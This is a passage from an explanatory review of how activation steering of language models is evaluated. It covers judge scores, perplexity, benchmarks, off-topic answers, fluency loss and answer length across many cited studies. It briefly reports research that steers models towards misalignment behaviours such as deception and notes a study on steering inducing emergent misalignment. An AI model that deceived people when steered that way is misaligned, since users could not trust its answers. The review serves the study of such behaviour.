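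Even a well-tested score at one steering strength gives less information than a curve over many strengths. Suppose that, at the strengths that give their best overall scores, method A reaches 1.0 for concept expression and 1.6 for relevance, while method B reaches 1.3 and 1.1. Neither is clearly better. But if B reaches 1.0 for concept expression and 1.7 for relevance at a lower strength, which its single score would not show, then B is the better choice for anyone who needs only that much of the concept.

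A curve also lets users choose their own trade-off. The harmonic mean treats all three scores alike, but a company running a help desk might accept a weaker tone to avoid off-target answers. The units of α differ between methods, so Yang and colleagues plot side effects against concept expression. Readers can then compare the methods' side effects at the same level of concept expression.

### Perplexity and type-token ratio

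Some measures need no judge. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Researchers use perplexity in two main ways. They can use an unsteered model to score a steered answer, where a high value suggests strange or broken text. They can also use the steered model to score ordinary text it didn't generate, where a rise shows that steering has made its predictions worse. Raj used the second method with 32,768 tokens of Wikipedia text per model. Perplexity rose by 6.63% on average, and stronger interventions generally raised it more, even though Raj had chosen the strengths to protect the three benchmarks.

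Steering is meant to cause some changes in perplexity. Turner and colleagues counted it as a success when their wedding vector made wedding-related text less surprising to the model. Perplexity also can't show that an answer misses the question, since a fluent description of a picnic is easy to predict even if the question was about something else. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing either, because a model stuck in a loop produces very predictable text.

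The *type-token ratio* is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "Joy and laughter and joy and laughter" has three different words out of seven, a ratio of 0.43. Repetitive text has a low ratio, but a random jumble of words can have a high one. The ratio also falls as normal text gets longer, because words such as "the" keep coming back. If steering made answers longer, the ratio would fall even without unusual repetition, so researchers should compare passages of the same length.

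The settings used to generate the text can also affect the results. Wu and colleagues applied no penalty for repeated tokens, because they wanted to match ordinary use, but they note that many steering studies do apply one. Such a penalty can suppress loops that steering would otherwise cause, making the steered model look more fluent than it would without one.

### Capability benchmarks

A *capability benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A lower score after steering suggests that the intervention damaged an ability unrelated to the target concept.

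Yang and colleagues score MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers, so the model doesn't write anything. A lower score can show that steering interferes with recalling or using facts, but it can't show that steering makes written answers rambling or repetitive.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing a certain number of bullet points or ending with a given phrase. Yang and colleagues let the model write up to 1,024 tokens per answer. The test can detect when a steered model stops following instructions about form. It is much worse at checking content, because three bullet points about a picnic would satisfy a request for three bullet points about evolution.

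Good results on one benchmark don't guarantee good results on another. Raj chose strengths that kept estimated losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within three percentage points, then tried the same settings on GSM8K, which has school math problems that the model solves in writing. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. With only 64 questions per setting, the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result.

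### Multiple-choice tests and open-ended answers

Many early steering studies measured success with multiple-choice questions. The researcher gives the model two options, one of which shows the target behaviour, and checks whether steering makes that option's letter more likely. This test is precise, takes little compute and needs no judge.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, showed that a multiple-choice test can give a misleading result. They steered the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model towards corrigibility, the willingness to let people change it, and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose "yes" when they listed "yes" and "no" as options, but when they asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

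A multiple-choice question already contains the wanted answer, so the vector only has to make one letter more likely than the other. In an open-ended answer, the model has to produce the behaviour itself and sustain it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) similarly points out that in real use, steering must last for the whole response.

A single open-ended answer can mislead too. Pres and colleagues also steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked it to choose between a car now and a better one in a year. It chose to wait, which seemed to show that steering had failed, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39% at the deciding word, so another run could easily have gone the other way. They recommend testing open-ended answers, examining the model's probabilities, comparing with the unsteered model and using a measure that works across behaviours.

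Later work found that multiple-choice tests can either overstate or understate a vector's effect on open-ended answers. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested published vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector did well on multiple-choice questions but produced no detectable increase in refusal in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector showed no gain on multiple choice but made open-ended answers more sycophantic. In Raj's open-ended tests, steering also raised and lowered sycophancy as intended but could not raise refusal above its normal level.

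A false success may occur because a vector has learned the answer letter instead of its meaning. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters. Under all five new assignments, the vectors still pushed more towards the original letters than towards the original meanings. On another dataset, about the morality of everyday actions, they pushed more towards the meanings. Panickssery and colleagues shuffled the letters to prevent this problem, so it probably doesn't explain the refusal result.

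### What a token limit hides

In their open-ended tests, Wu and colleagues cut off every answer at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. Yang and colleagues use the same limit for their three judged scores. Many of the sample answers in AxBench break off mid-sentence. One ends with "It's a beautiful" and still gets 2 for fluency, as the judge's instructions allow.

AxBench cuts answers off at 128 tokens, so an answer that would have ended after 150 tokens appears as long as one that would have run to 3,000. Its scores therefore cannot show whether steering makes full answers longer. They also don't reflect loops or changes of subject that begin after the cutoff.

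A higher limit reveals some of these cases. Raj first limited answers to about 2,000 tokens, then reran the unfinished ones with a limit of 4,096. The test compared sets of three answers to the same prompt, one unsteered and one steered in each direction. In 12 of the 288 sets, a steered answer still hadn't ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven from steering it away from refusal and five from steering it towards hallucination (making things up). Raj removed these sets before the judge scored the rest, so the reported averages leave out the answers that ran on longest.

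## Do steered answers stray from the question?

Strong steering makes answers stray from the question. How often this happens at strengths people would use in practice is less clear, because the study with the most striking figures seems to average over many strengths, including some that ruin the text.

Answers stray in different ways. In a *replacement*, the answer is about the target concept instead of the question's topic, as when an explanation of natural selection turned into a description of a picnic. In an *insertion*, the answer still deals with the question but brings in the concept where it doesn't belong, as in the version that opened with a vibrant meadow and then returned to evolution. An answer can also *lose its thread*, so that its sentences stop following from one another and stick to neither the question nor the concept.

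An insertion isn't strictly off-target, since the user still gets an answer, and studies score it differently. The AxBench judge can give full marks for relevance to an answer that includes an irrelevant mention of a meadow, while other judges deduct points for digressions. A relevance score from one study may therefore reflect failures that another study ignores.

### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature strengthened. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Both replies do what the user asked, so they are insertions, although they are mostly about the bridge.

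The model's answer to a question about its physical form changed more. According to Anthropic's research summary, Claude normally replied that it was an AI model and had no physical form, but with the feature strengthened, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The concept replaced the true answer, but the reply still addressed the question, so a judge that scored only relevance might find nothing wrong with it.

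These answers strayed even though the concept had been identified correctly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found that the texts that activated the feature most strongly were nearly all references to the bridge. Similar bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions activated it more weakly. A direction can therefore represent the concept the experimenter intended and still push that concept into answers where it doesn't belong.

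According to Anthropic, the steered model brought up the bridge in answer to almost any query, even when it wasn't relevant. But Anthropic built the demonstration to make the effect visible and published no count of how many answers strayed from the question.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (since retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) measured relevance. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories. The behaviours ranged from formatting habits, such as double spacing, to impersonations of public figures, such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing.

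For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to bring it out and five for the opposite or neutral behaviour. They paired every prompt with 20 questions, recorded the activations at layer 15, about halfway through the model, and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations. They then added this vector at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance, and deducted relevance points for digressions and hallucinations.

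Bas and Novak compared steering with ordinary prompting. For the prompting baselines, they put a description of the persona before the question and gave both to the same Llama model and to a larger OpenAI model. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

Bas and Novak conclude that steered models "frequently lose track of the user's prompt" and turn entirely to the steered behaviour. The average scores alone don't establish this. Coherence fell about as far as relevance, so many of the low-scoring answers may have been incoherent rather than fluent but off-topic. Bas and Novak also saw more repetition and non sequiturs under steering, which is consistent with that explanation. Hallucination was also one of the 50 behaviours, and the judge's deductions would have penalised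 successful steering towards it.

As steering strength increased, the trait became more visible, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then faded. Relevance and coherence fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly style or formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

Bas and Novak also could not tell in advance which behaviours would steer well. They expected a larger gap between the positive and negative examples to produce a better vector, but across the 50 behaviours that gap had almost no correlation with the trait score (−0.045). The number of examples mattered more, as vectors built from more of them could be used at higher strengths before the answers broke down.

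### Personality traits and public figures

Steering produced the trait much better in some categories than in others. The table gives mean trait scores for steering and for prompting the same Llama model.

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
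| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits but nearly 38 points lower for public figures. The answers about public figures also got worse early as the steering strength increased.

Bas and Novak explain this as a difference between disposition and knowledge. An extravert can answer any question in an extraverted way, so the vector only has to change the manner of the reply. To answer as Marie Curie, the model also needs facts about her life and work. A prompt that describes Curie leads the model to use those facts, but they argue that the vector doesn't unless the conversation has already done so.

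Golden Gate Claude doesn't fit this explanation well, because steering it towards a single landmark produced answers that mentioned the bridge's toll and fog. But it involved a different model and a different kind of vector, and Bas and Novak tested only one layer of one model. They acknowledge that steering at another layer might work better for the behaviours that failed.

The 90.8 for personality traits also measures only the trait, so an unmistakably extraverted answer could score highly without addressing the question. Bas and Novak warn that their judge may have favoured exaggerated answers because the trait is easier to detect in them.

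### What the average of 44.0 includes

Bas and Novak describe their relevance figures as aggregates "across all trials". Their experiment covered steering strengths from 1 to 20, and they don't tie the 44.0 figure to a single strength, so it probably includes answers from strengths at which relevance was close to zero.

Averaging across strengths can make steering look worse than it would be for a user who chose the strength carefully. If relevance were 80 at the lower half of the strengths and 8 at the upper half, the mean would be 44, but a user who chose from the lower half would get 80. The upper strengths here were also very high. Bas and Novak don't mention rescaling their vectors, so a strength of 20 would move an activation by twenty times the difference between the positive and negative averages. Only twice that difference was enough to make the Llama 2 model endorse an all-dessert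 diet.

The trait scores only partly support this reading. Persona archetypes had some of the highest peaks of any category yet averaged 67.1, as one would expect if the average included strengths well past the peak. But Bas and Novak also write that personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner, which is hard to reconcile with their average of 90.8 over strengths up to 20. Bas and Novak may have computed the trait scores from a different set of runs than the relevance scores.

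The 44.0 therefore probably overstates the harm at a well-chosen strength, though the size of the overstatement can't be calculated from the paper. Some harm would remain, because relevance was already falling while the trait was still growing stronger. Yang and colleagues, who fixed one strength per method, found that difference of means lowered the relevance of Gemma-2-2B's answers by 0.265 points on the scale from 0 to 2, though the answers also expressed little of the concept.

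### Recovery in the middle of an answer

An average relevance of 44 could mean that every answer is partly relevant, or that some are fine and the rest are useless. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) points to the second pattern in a different set of steered models, whose first attempts at an answer tended to be either mostly on-topic or completely derailed. A few derailed answers returned to the question while the steering was still on.

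They gave five instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 everyday requests, such as how to add two fractions or organise a closet. While a model answered, they took an autoencoder feature unrelated to the request and added it to the activation at every generated token. To make sure it was unrelated, they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers to that request. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because it is hard to tell when an answer has strayed towards something abstract.

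Without steering, the models averaged about 90 out of 100 on these requests. McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts would average about 30. Because they chose strengths that would derail answers, the study can show what happens after steering derails an answer, but not how often it does.

The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored the text before and after each one. It took points off for any trace of the steered concept, however slight. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while it was steered with a feature for body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75, though it still included an irrelevant reference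 to Snell's law, a rule from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. Vectors made from random Wikipedia article titles gave a similar rate in this model, 3.6%, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on autoencoder features. Each of the other models, which had 2 to 27 billion weights, restarted and improved fewer than 1% of its steered answers. Without steering, no model restarted any of 7,892 answers, so steering caused the restarts.

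Recovery is therefore rare even in the model that does it most. Some first attempts needed no correction, but if those made up a third of the total, fewer than 6% of the rest recovered. McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether the 70B model stands out because of its size, its architecture or its training. They also steered it at a layer they chose because recoveries there were easier to interpret.

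Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the chosen ones. Weaker steering left little to correct, and much stronger steering made the text too repetitive for a restart to help.

### Why some answers recover

A model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or just because it has read its own off-topic text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues switched steering off and gave the model the opening of a derailed answer as the start of its own reply. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering left on for the same requests, the model restarted in only 2 to 3% of answers, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

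Staying on the question afterwards is harder to explain. One possibility is that the first few relevant sentences keep the rest relevant. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 answers that had recovered, using a separate relevance score:

| Text that the judge scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered from the start | 8.7 |
| Steered, after a relevant opening written without steering | 30.4 |
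| The part of the original answer after the restart | 54.5 |

A relevant opening accounted for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of a correction may guide the text better than an ordinary opening, or that other internal mechanisms in the model counteract the steering. Selection may also explain some of the remaining gap, because all 447 original answers were known successes, while the other two rows come from new attempts that could fail.

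They also identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers shuffled to other questions. Deleting these features reduced restarts in the 70B model from 7.4% to 5.5%, while deleting random features of similar activity did not. About half of the 26 were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so the set is not a simple detector for straying.

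An instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told the 70B model to stop and "force yourself to get back on track" if it went off-topic, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a restart that improved the answer rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. First attempts were no better. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

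These rates exclude answers that gradually return to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect these returns, but dropped it after a person rated 40 of the answers. The answers that the judge scored 8 or more out of 10 for recovery averaged 3.3 from the human rater. Tests with a 128-token limit would also miss some of the explicit recoveries.

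## Do steered answers become less fluent?

Steering can make an answer less fluent even when the answer stays on the question. Weak steering usually does little harm. Stronger steering makes the wording awkward and repetitive, and eventually the model writes loops or unreadable text. The strength at which this happens depends on the model, the target concept and the steering method. Some learned methods reduce fluency very little.

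### From awkward wording to loops

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) includes steered summaries that show early signs of lost fluency. Most of the sentences are still grammatical, but the wording is odd, phrases recur and some of the facts are wrong. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, was given a news story about Finnair, an airline criticised on social media for flying over Ukraine after the MH17 disaster. When steered towards negative sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that the cause of the crash might include "the failure of the pilots to fly by the safety of the pilots". When steered towards positive sentiment, it wrote that Finnair had won praise, and it used the phrase "a great relief for passengers" twice.

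Stronger steering makes the model repeat itself. Braun and colleagues found that the same model filled much of a summary with the word "and" when steered hard away from toxicity, and wrote one swear word over and over when steered hard towards it.

A single word can make steered output collapse. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) computed a vector for explaining things by analogy. The output collapsed when the vector's strength was above 2, and Xu traced the problem to the word "Imagine", which often begins such explanations. The direction for that word contributed about 10% of the vector's norm. It did no visible harm at low strengths but overwhelmed everything else at high ones, so Xu removed it from the vector before running the main tests.

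### Summaries at different strengths

Braun and colleagues tested thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They asked for one-sentence summaries of chat conversations, three-sentence summaries of news articles and ten-sentence summaries of scientific papers. They computed difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, and tested them at strengths from −5 to 5.

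Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability as intended. According to Braun and colleagues, quality fell substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. Toxicity was harder to add, probably because safety training had made the models avoid it. Toxic text rarely appeared below a strength of 2, but quality was already falling steeply above 1, so the models tended to repeat toxic words over and over instead of writing toxic summaries.

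To check their automatic measures, they had GPT-5-mini rate a sample of 250 summaries from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for steering towards simpler language, and the share of each text's two-word sequences that were distinct.

| Strength | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
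| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Fluency drops sharply between strengths 1 and 1.5, so a user who treated 2 as the safe limit would already get poor text. Braun and colleagues found that steered text first includes invented facts that suit the target, then becomes repetitive at higher strengths. In this table, however, fluency falls sooner than faithfulness. The target may explain the difference, since simplifying a summary changes its wording, while making it happier can require different facts.

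Manual checks support that explanation. Braun and colleagues looked for contradictions between summary and source in 25 news summaries per setting. In Llama 3.2 1B, they found 4 without steering, 10 and 9 with sentiment steering at −1.5 and 1.5, and 7 and 5 with readability steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 1 without steering, 3 and 4 with sentiment steering, and 2 with readability steering at −1.5. Both models produced more contradictions when steered, but the larger model's counts are too small to tell much about sentiment and readability separately.

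Adding a matching instruction to the prompt reduced the need for strong steering. Shifting the average sentiment of Gemma 3 12B's summaries by about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 took a steering strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 when the prompt asked for the same sentiment. Braun and colleagues found that prompting plus moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality. Above a strength of 1, though, the combination could damage the text more than steering alone. Prompting alone barely affected quality, and in the larger models it controlled the summaries about as well as steering did.

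They also tried switching the vector off at any token whose activation was already further towards the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the control.

### Where the breaking point lies

Larger models often stay fluent at higher steering strengths. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, steering increased the target behaviour up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. At higher strengths, the effect shrank and the models began to produce gibberish. In open-ended answers, coherence also fell much faster in the smaller model as strength increased.

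Part of this difference may come from scale. Hao and colleagues multiplied the raw difference between two averages by the strength, and that difference may be smaller relative to the 70B model's activations. They note that the larger model's curve looks like a horizontally stretched copy of the smaller one's, as a difference in scale would produce.

Even a large model can become incoherent when steered very strongly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3.5-27B that added vectors at all of the first 16 layers. At a strength of 3, only 63 of 313 answers scored above 50 for coherence, and at a strength of 5, only 4 did. Some of the failed answers repeated the same markers and others were nearly empty, so incoherent answers are not always long and repetitive.

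The effect on fluency also depends on the model family. Even after Xu removed "Imagine" from the analogy vector, scores for fluency, analogy quality and instruction following all fell in Gemma-2 models at strengths of 1.5 and above. In Qwen-2.5 models, all three were still rising at 2, the highest strength tested. Coherence also collapses earlier when steering adds an extreme trait than when it suppresses one, according to *Steering at the Source* (2026).

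### Sixty concepts in eight models

The most detailed study of fluency is *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026). The study used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion weights and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The 60 target concepts were mostly everyday nouns such as carrot, golf and kidney, plus category names such as vegetable and sport.

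For each concept, another model wrote 400 sentences. Macocco and colleagues used these sentences to fine-tune with LoRA and to fit three steering methods:

- Inference-time intervention, here with directions taken from a classifier.
- Contrastive activation addition, applied to the attention output of every layer.
- Linear AcT, which learns a linear map that makes activations from other text resemble activations from text about the concept.

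For comparison, they also simply told the model that it specialised in the concept.

Macocco and colleagues used short test prompts unrelated to the concepts, such as "Describe a place" or "Tell a story". For each combination of concept, method and model, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens, with no repetition penalty. A judge model, OLMo2-32B, scored concept presence, fluency and instruction following from 0 to 2, using an adapted version of the AxBench instructions. Allowing 300 tokens made little difference to the comparisons.

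In the base models, steering methods that successfully added the concept made answers much less fluent and much worse at following the prompt. Repetition explains at least part of the loss. For example, linear AcT made SmolLM3 repeatedly write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which a judge would count as including the concept but which is useless as a description or a story. Among the steering methods, contrastive activation addition best balanced adding the concept, staying fluent and following the prompt. Prompting and fine-tuning added the concepts more successfully than any steering method and kept the text more fluent. When asked to tell a myth, the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B began a story about a lone carrot thriving through a long, dark night.

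Steering also became less effective as the Qwen3 models grew, while prompting became more effective. But Braun and colleagues found that steering gave stronger control in larger models. The two studies had different targets and applied the vectors in different places, so a new model may not follow either trend.

The ranking reversed when the task was to remove something. Macocco and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic text and tried to keep the continuations non-toxic. All three steering methods did this better than prompting or fine-tuning, often by a wide margin. However, the researchers tested removal only on toxicity, and they used ready-made prompts without searching for better ones.

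### Why perplexity misses repetition

Macocco and colleagues used an outside model, OLMo2-13B, to measure the perplexity of each continuation. Across 48 combinations of model and method (including the unsteered models), the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0, so perplexity did not predict which combinations were judged fluent.

One reason is that loops are so predictable. Suppose that each of the first 10 tokens in a text has a probability of 1/20, and that the next 90 tokens repeat them with a probability of 0.95 each. The perplexity is

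$$\exp\left(\frac{10\ln 20 - 90\ln 0.95}{100}\right) \approx 1.4$$

The first ten tokens alone have a perplexity of 20, so by this measure the repetition makes the text look much better. Good writing can score badly for the opposite reason, because unusual words are hard to predict. Short texts tend to score badly too, since they give the measuring model little context. The study's own examples show both problems:

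| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| A plain statement about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A fact about the population of London | 14.41 |
| A literary sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

This flaw matters when researchers score the generated text. Hao and colleagues instead used perplexity to measure how likely the unsteered model's answers were under the steered model. Even at a strength of 1, those answers became less likely on almost every topic. This shows that steering shifted the model away from its usual answers, but not that its new ones were badly written.

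The type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) had a rank correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Two copies of the carrot sentence contain 6 different words out of 20, a ratio of 0.3, and ten copies have a ratio of 0.06. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which repeats only one word and has a ratio of 0.92.

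The 0.81 comes from averages over many texts, so it is better evidence for comparing methods than for judging a single answer. It may also partly reflect length, since the tuned models' texts were typically both shorter and more fluent, and shortness alone raises the ratio. The ratio works here because repetition was the main fault. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect the subtler faults of better steering methods, and it would also miss a nearly empty answer.

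### How the judge compared with people

These findings depend on the judge, so Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. They measured agreement with a linear kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On a scale from 0 to 2, a one-point disagreement counts half as much as a two-point disagreement.

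| Score | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept presence | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

The judge and the human raters gave the same fluency score in about 85% of cases and rarely differed by two points. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still lower than for concept presence, possibly because most of the texts were fluent and two raters who usually give a 2 will often agree by chance.

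In 176 of the disagreements on instruction following, the judge gave 2 and the human rater gave 1, mostly because the model had only elaborated on the prompt. For example, when told to "Explain a belief", one model defined the word "belief" but never described a belief, and the judge accepted this as an answer. Excluding such cases, agreement was close to that for the other scores. The judge also gave 72% of all continuations full marks for instruction following, so it probably overrated some weak answers.

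### Fluency loss by method

Most of the steering methods in these studies are simple, and better ones can add more of a concept with less loss of fluency. Yang and colleagues measured how much fluency Gemma-2-2B-it lost, on a scale from 0 to 2, with each method at its chosen strength. Heyman and Vandeputte's method learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and varies its strength from token to token. It is called A-PSR when applied at every layer and S-PSR when applied at one.

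| Method | Loss on English prompts | Loss on prompts in four other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| S-PSR | 0.38 | 0.34 |

A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 points, about four times as much as difference of means, yet lost much less fluency than that method. Strong steering therefore doesn't have to produce broken text. But not every learned method preserves fluency, since S-PSR is also learned and has the largest loss in the table on English prompts. Of the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues compared across languages, nine lost more fluency on the Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts than on the English ones, so testing a vector only on prompts like those used to build it can underestimate the loss.

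Moderate steering can raise fluency scores. In Xu's study, adding the analogy vector at the best strength increased judged fluency in six of seven instruction-tuned models. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 3.96 to 4.31 on a scale from 1 to 5. But asking for an analogy in the prompt raised the score further, to 4.66, so the judge may rate explanations with analogies as easier to read.

### Does instruction tuning make models harder to steer?

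In the instruction-tuned models that Macocco and colleagues tested, steering barely added the target concepts. The continuations were almost perfectly fluent, followed instructions well, and were mostly indistinguishable from those of the unsteered model. Given "Imagine a world", for example, a tuned model described a convincing world but left out the target concept. Steering still reduced toxicity in these models, though less than in the base versions. If this resistance were general, it would be a serious problem, because the chatbots that people want to steer are instruction-tuned.

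Several results count against a general rule. Yang and colleagues used only tuned models and still obtained large effects from learned methods. Xu compared base and tuned versions of seven models, and the tuned version of every model scored higher after steering. The gap was large for Gemma-2-9B (3.90 against 1.36 on the five-point scale) and very small for Qwen-2.5-14B (3.14 against 3.05). Xu attributes the small gaps in the Qwen family to instruction data that its developers included in the first stage of training.

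However, Xu's score combines analogy quality with fluency and instruction following. The base Gemma models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for following instructions with or without steering, so their combined score would have been low even if the vector had worked. The change within a tuned model is better evidence. In the tuned Gemma-2-9B, the vector raised analogy quality from 2.74 to 3.53, while random vectors of the same size had no effect on the combined score.

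Tuned models also respond well to steering when the output is short. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered eight tuned models towards calling a different software tool from the one the user's request needed. The models switched to the chosen tool in 56 to 78% of test pairs, and steering generally worked better on tuned than on base versions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar advantage for tuned models on simple word tasks such as giving an antonym. Tuning raised average steering accuracy by 0.21 in Llama, 0.09 in Gemma and 0.07 in Mistral. Neither result shows that a tuned model would stay on an unrelated topic for a hundred tokens.

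The type of target may explain part of the conflict. Instruction tuning trains a model to stick to the request, and an analogy helps to answer a request for an explanation, while a carrot has no obvious place in a description of a celebration. Steering strength may matter too, but Macocco and colleagues scored only one setting per method and model, so we can't tell from their results whether stronger steering would have added the concept or how it would have affected the text. One result hints at the answer for simple vectors. At the strength with the best overall score, difference of means on the tuned Gemma-2-2B raised concept expression by only 0.31 points and lowered fluency by 0.26 points.

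## Do steered answers become longer?

Steering can make answers longer, but some vectors make them shorter. When researchers steer towards a trait unrelated to length, such as honesty, they rarely report how long the answers are, and the few published counts are inconsistent. Most of the evidence comes from experiments designed to change length.

### Four kinds of long answer

A model normally ends its answer by generating a special end-of-text token. If it never does, the answer continues until the software cuts it off at the experimenter's length limit.

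| Kind | What fills the answer | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | The same points in more words | Tokens per point |
| Added concept material | Passages about the target concept | Share of the text about the concept |
| Looping | The same words until the limit | Repeated word sequences |
| Failure to stop | New sentences until the limit | Missing end-of-text token |

The account of natural selection that opened in a vibrant meadow includes extra material about the steered concept. Padding is closest to what people usually mean by verbosity and is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as a point.

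Ordinary verbosity ratings don't separate repetition from added detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgements of model answers, tells raters to count a long response as verbose whether it is repetitive or full of "rich and insightful detail". That may suit general chatbot ratings, but it would give a steered model that repeats itself the same score as one that explains more.

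Average length can also be misleading, because one very long answer can raise it. Suppose ten unsteered answers have 200 tokens each. After steering, nine still have 200 and one loops until it reaches a limit of 2,048. The mean rises to about 385, while the median stays at 200.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, counted failed answers separately and took the median length of the rest. An answer failed if it was highly repetitive or had no end-of-text token within 2,048 tokens. Excluding failures can make the median too low because they are often the longest answers, so readers also need the failure rate.

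### Steering towards honesty and compassion

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) counted tokens while steering towards traits other than length in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave two models a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. In the simplest version, they added a fixed vector to every token's activation, at strengths from 1 to 5.

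In Llama-3.3-70B, honesty steering left answer length roughly stable. Compassion steering raised the average from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and 5. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so almost every answer must have reached it or come close. If even four of the 40 answers had stayed at 360 tokens, the average could not have exceeded 958.

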